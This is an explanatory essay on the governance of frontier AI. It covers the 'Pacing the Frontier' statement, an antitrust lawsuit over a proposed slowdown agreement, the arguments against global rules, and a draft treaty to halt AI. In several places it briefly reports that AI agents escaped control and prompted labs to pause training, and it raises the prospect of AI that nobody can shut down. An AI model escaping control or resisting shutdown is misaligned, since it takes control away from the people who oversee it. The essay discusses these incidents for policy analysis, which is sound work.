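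American AI companies faced unpredictable national policy in 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration's plans for vetting models left some in the industry longing for a return to Biden-style regulation. This shows that some companies disliked the uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much the uncertainty harmed them. An international agreement would help only if it were more stable than national policy, and great powers can withdraw from agreements too.

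The claim that trust speeds adoption is the weakest of the three. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 70% of people thought AI needed regulation and only 46% were willing to trust it, but 66% already used it regularly. Distrust evidently doesn't keep most people away from chatbots. It may matter more to a hospital or a power company, which could be liable for a model's mistakes.

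Avoiding accidents may be a bigger gain. OpenAI paused its own model training after the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company roughly $20 billion. A serious AI accident could halt development for longer than any test would, and frightened governments might stop careful developers along with careless ones.

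### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that warned of AI outrunning human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This would prepare for a slowdown, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

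The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the startup Thinking Machines. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made on publication day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August.

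OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to slow or pause development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Most employees at both companies didn't sign, however. According to a rough count reproduced by thezvi and based on LinkedIn staff numbers, signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Senior researchers were overrepresented, and almost nobody from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed.

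Several signatories had serious doubts about what they were requesting:

- **It might backfire.** Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a sudden one in a crisis.
- **Badly chosen limits could stifle innovation.** Dawn Song of Meta called pacing heavy-handed and warned against arbitrary thresholds that don't capture the real risk.
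- **It could concentrate power.** Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a slowdown would leave AI in a few hands.
- **Secret models could escape the rules.** Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules for public models alone would push the strongest abilities into private systems.
- **Companies could capture the regulator.** Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave only "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" for this reason and because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology.

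Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means. The statement leaves open whether governments would limit computing power, the use of AI in research, or something else. That vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, but it also means the signatories may disagree as soon as anyone proposes a specific rule.

Outside critics went further, and The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China. It also in effect raises the question of why companies need Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The signatories answer that a company that stopped alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. That explains why they want a common rule, but it is no reason for a company to skip precautions that would hardly slow it down.

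### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies that coordinate without waiting for governments may break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit production, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing whether the overall effect on competition is good or bad.

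Sharing reports of escaped agents and agreeing on how to measure a dangerous ability should both be fairly safe under that test. An agreement to postpone better models is much riskier, since customers would go without products that competition would have given them.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. He suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon added that the companies needn't wait for an exemption, and his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

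Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States and are seeking triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. An example with invented figures shows why company lawyers worry. If 20 million people paid $20 a month and a slowdown made a year's service worth 5% less, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million when tripled.

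According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made a deal that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

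The plaintiffs also accept that a company may slow down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI did this again in September, when it paused training after another escape, according to Fortune. The plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their case may be weakest on the agreement itself, because it is not obvious that several executives agreed to do anything specific by praising an essay.

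Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration has since dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

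Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also rejected an exemption. Several wanted guidance instead, perhaps through letters in which the Justice Department reviews a company's plan in advance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price because cheap work might be dangerous. The court held that competitors may not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

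Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows companies to do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The agencies are also revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Clear examples in the new version could settle whether companies may share test results or warn each other before a dangerous release.

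It is safer for governments to coordinate the pace of AI development than for companies to do it themselves. If the United States and China each required a delay by law, their companies would be obeying it rather than making a private bargain. Officials who answer to the public would also decide how long the delay lasted, instead of the companies that might profit from it.

### The case against global rules

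Some opponents think that even modest international rules would be a mistake. President Trump spoke for many of them in Shenzhen when he opposed regulation that might stifle AI. They argue that regulators have a standing reason to be too cautious. If a faulty model does harm, newspapers report it and officials lose their jobs. But if a rule delays a model that would have helped to find a cure, the patients who die never learn what they missed.

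A global rule would also make mistakes harder to notice. British doctors could prescribe beta blockers for angina years before American doctors could, and the British experience gave American critics evidence that the US regulator was too slow. If one authority had decided for both countries, nobody could have made the comparison. Countries that experiment separately will make more mistakes, but they can learn from each other's mistakes.

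The objection about incumbents rests on who writes the rules. Officials need technical advice, and the largest developers have the most experts to offer. Those developers can also meet requirements that would ruin a newcomer. According to Garrett Johnson and colleagues, websites dropped 15% of their outside technology suppliers within a week of GDPR taking effect, and were more likely to drop small ones, so Google's and Facebook's market shares grew. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising. Supporters of open weights fear that AI rules will favor incumbents too. Willison describes a rival letter from July that credits the tradition of building on existing technology with driving innovation. Anthropic didn't sign it, but denied ever wanting a ban on open weights.

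Finally, opponents expect any agreement to expand in scope. They argue that a body that begins by collecting incident reports will have staff, a budget and a reason to ask for more power after each accident. They therefore consider even mild measures dangerous, because they expect them to lead to severe ones.

These objections are strong against a worldwide licence that every developer would need. They are weaker against a duty to report escaped agents, because they then depend almost entirely on the prediction that the duty would lead to something worse. Exempting small developers would also address much of the worry about incumbents, though not the part about open weights. Letting countries experiment works only if each can survive its neighbours' mistakes, which is doubtful for a contagious germ or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

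### The case for a halt

Other critics object to coordination without halting innovation because they want the development of powerful AI to halt. Nate Soares of MIRI thought *Pacing the Frontier* was still far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

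The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong public support. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed by November 2025.

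Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense. He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry that admits its technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On that reading, the statement is close to a conditional delay, but the conditions are very demanding and it doesn't specify who would judge whether developers had met them. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, hoped to stigmatise the race until the American government stepped in. The institute's previous open letter, in March 2023, asked for a temporary pause, but no major company complied.

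Scher and colleagues at MIRI have worked out what a prohibition might look like as a treaty. Their draft, in the proceedings of a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), has these main terms:

- **Training:** States would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and would have to approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would be free.
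- **Chips:** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- **Research:** States would ban work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Exemptions:** People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.
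- **Control:** The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could later admit others.
- **Enforcement:** Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt a violator's project.

The training limit is far below the current frontier. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. Under the limit, people could keep using R1, but nobody could train another model like it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model.

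They dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like it could suddenly make a carefully chosen limit useless.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in solving AI alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wide agreement among experts on how to align superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that a shorter pause might reduce the danger, but they don't trust it to be enough. They also reject leaving alignment research to AI systems, because those systems might not be trustworthy or capable enough to solve the problem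 in time.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the world would lose beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets. Governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to oppress people, although Scher and colleagues think an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty and that technical progress could make it ineffective.

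Supporters of a halt can acknowledge the lives that AI could save. Suppose AI progress would save two million lives a year, so that a 20-year halt would mean 40 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the halt would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Someone who takes a 10% risk of extinction seriously may find that easy to believe, but a reduction that large is impossible if the risk is only one in 10,000, and removing that risk completely would save only 800,000 expected lives.

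The calculation also depends on a halt making the world safer, which isn't certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Even under a global treaty, leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the inspectors and racing to build superintelligence themselves. If there were such a project, the halt would have stopped careful companies while a secretive one carried on.

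Scher and colleagues propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between governments. Many supporters of ordinary safety rules want the same early steps but would stop there. Both groups could support an incident-reporting agreement, but opponents of global rules would notice that some of its backers openly regard it as a first step toward a ban.
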